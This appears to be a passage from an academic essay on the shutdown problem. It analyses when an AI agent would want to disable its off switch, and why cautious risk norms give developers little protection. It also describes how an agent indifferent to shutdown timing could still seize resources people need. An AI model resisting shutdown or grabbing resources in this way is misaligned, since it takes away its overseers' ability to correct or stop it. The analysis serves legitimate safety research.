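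The robot has this subgoal only if it cares about winning, understands that it can't win when it is off, and cares about nothing else that would count against disabling the switch. These conditions concern the robot's goals and understanding, not its dynamic choice norm. An agent that violates the axioms can meet these conditions, and one that satisfies all the axioms, such as the twitching robot, can fail to meet them.

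The norm matters more when resistance is a gamble, because the cautious agents in the earlier table required better odds before resisting than the expected utility maximizer did. A developer might use such caution to make resistance less attractive, but it would offer little protection against an AI that expected to succeed.

Incomplete preferences can remove a subgoal altogether, but only if the missing preference concerns what the subgoal would secure. An agent with no preference between early and late shutdown may still prefer more coins to fewer at each shutdown time. It could therefore accept an early shutdown but, before then, take resources that people need.
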